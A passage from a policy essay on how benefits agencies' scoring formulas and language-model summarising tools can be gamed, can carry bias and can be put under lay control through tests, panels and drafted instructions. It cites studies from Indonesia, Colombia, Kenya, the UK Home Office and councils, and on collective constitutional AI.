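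False answers could substantially reduce the number of wrong claims the city finds. Suppose it uses only the district to choose which claims to inspect, and finds 85 wrong ones. If 20 of the people who made them give an address elsewhere, the city will find about 67, not many more than random inspections would. But these people would have to know that their claims were wrong, and many errors are honest mistakes, as the low rate of fraud findings in France suggests.

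Some of the best evidence comes from anti-poverty programmes, which often score households by their possessions. For *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the Indonesian government on a census of 25 million households. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey. Television sales had not fallen, so people were underreporting their televisions rather than buying fewer. The difference in answers later faded. Publishing a weight might have had a stronger effect than adding a question to a form.

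In Colombia, officials seem to have been mostly responsible for manipulating a poverty score that determined who qualified for welfare programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that when local officials received the formula, households suddenly began to cluster just on the eligible side of the threshold. The clustering was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using eligibility to win votes. Keeping the formula from claimants would not have prevented this, because the officials who handled the surveys already had it.

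Agencies can also design a model to resist gaming. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in Kenya that paid people according to rules based on their phone use. When people knew the rules, those that accounted for some habits being easier to change than others worked better than those fitted in the usual way. A benefits office could likewise put less weight on answers it cannot verify and more on records from third parties.

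Random inspections are another defence. If the invented city used its original model to choose 450 people for inspection and picked the other 50 at random from everyone else, it would find about four fewer wrong claims. But nobody could be sure of avoiding inspection, and the city would learn whether the published factors still predicted errors.

Publishing a model's code may also discourage honesty. Because Cnaf's score counts corrections to pre-filled income, a claimant who reads the code might leave a mistake uncorrected, even one that costs her money, to avoid an inspection. This is a much better reason to reconsider the factor than to hide it. A panel can decide how much accuracy to give up for a model that everyone can read, but its vote cannot determine how people will respond, so the agency has to measure that afterward.

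### Models that read case files

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works from text and needs no list of factors. "Catch and Revoke", which searches students' social media posts, shows how much can depend on how an AI tool interprets what people write. Removing a factor from a language model is very difficult. A case file that never mentions a claimant's migration background may still reveal it through her name, first language and the country where she went to school. Deleting all of these might also delete facts that help her.

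Governments already use language models on sensitive records. The United Kingdom's Home Office tested a tool that summarises interviews with asylum seekers. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. But the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Newer models may make fewer mistakes. Caseworkers still made the decisions, but a caseworker who relies on a summary cannot consider a threat or an injury that it leaves out.

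British councils use AI to transcribe and summarise social workers' meetings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, interviewed social workers about these tools for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). Many valued the time they saved, but one described a summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. Such an error could harm a family for years if it stays on file.

Agencies direct these models partly through prompts, which are instructions written in ordinary language. This should make lay control easier, because a claimant can object to a sentence without knowing how to interpret a model's weights. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (ProPublica, 2025) describes how a US government software engineer told a language model to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, including those that did not directly support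 patient care. The model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it sometimes invented the contract's value. A nurse or a patient could have explained why equipment maintenance matters to care, and anyone could have objected to judging a contract by its opening pages.

But an instruction controls a language model less reliably than a weight controls a formula. The city could write "ignore the claimant's migration background", and the model's summaries might still differ between people called Anna and people called Amina, which the city could find out only by testing the model.

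Test cases give lay people more dependable control than a vote does. Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) took real care records of 617 people from a London council, created versions that differed only in the person's gender, and compared the summaries that several language models wrote. Google's Gemma described men's health problems in stronger terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable difference. A council that uses such summaries to decide who needs care could therefore give women less help, even if no one told the model to consider gender.

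A panel could choose such tests without understanding how the model works. It could ask for pairs of files that differ only in name, nationality or disability, and say which differences between the summaries it would not accept. Claimants could add situations that officials might overlook, such as missing an appointment because of a hospital stay. These tests can miss problems, because changing a name leaves related details unchanged, and a model that passes 500 tests may still fail on the next file. The agency would also have to repeat the tests whenever its supplier updates the model.

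The supplier has usually trained the model to follow general principles before the agency writes any instructions. In 2023, Anthropic, an AI company, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes how the researchers turned the statements with broad support into a written constitution and trained a model on it. Compared with a model trained on the company's own principles, this one showed less social bias in tests and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Researchers still chose the participants, edited the statements and decided how to train the model on them.

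Later exercises have also left the final decision with the company. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge model responses, compared their views with its written rules, and adopted some of the changes they suggested. Anthropic's own staff wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with feedback from outside experts. General principles for a chatbot are also far from what a benefits claimant needs. A benefits office could let claimants draft the instructions for its model, for example that every summary must include the reason a person gives for missing a deadline, and then test whether the model follows them.

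Instructions and tests give only partial control over a summarising tool, so the decision whether to use it at all matters more than it does for a formula. A panel could compare staff who have the summaries with staff who read the whole file, and reject the tool if it makes staff decisions worse or harms particular groups. But the question may never reach a panel, because even under the permission rule that Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes for predictive models, an agency could buy the tool as ordinary office software, although its summaries determine which facts a caseworker sees first.
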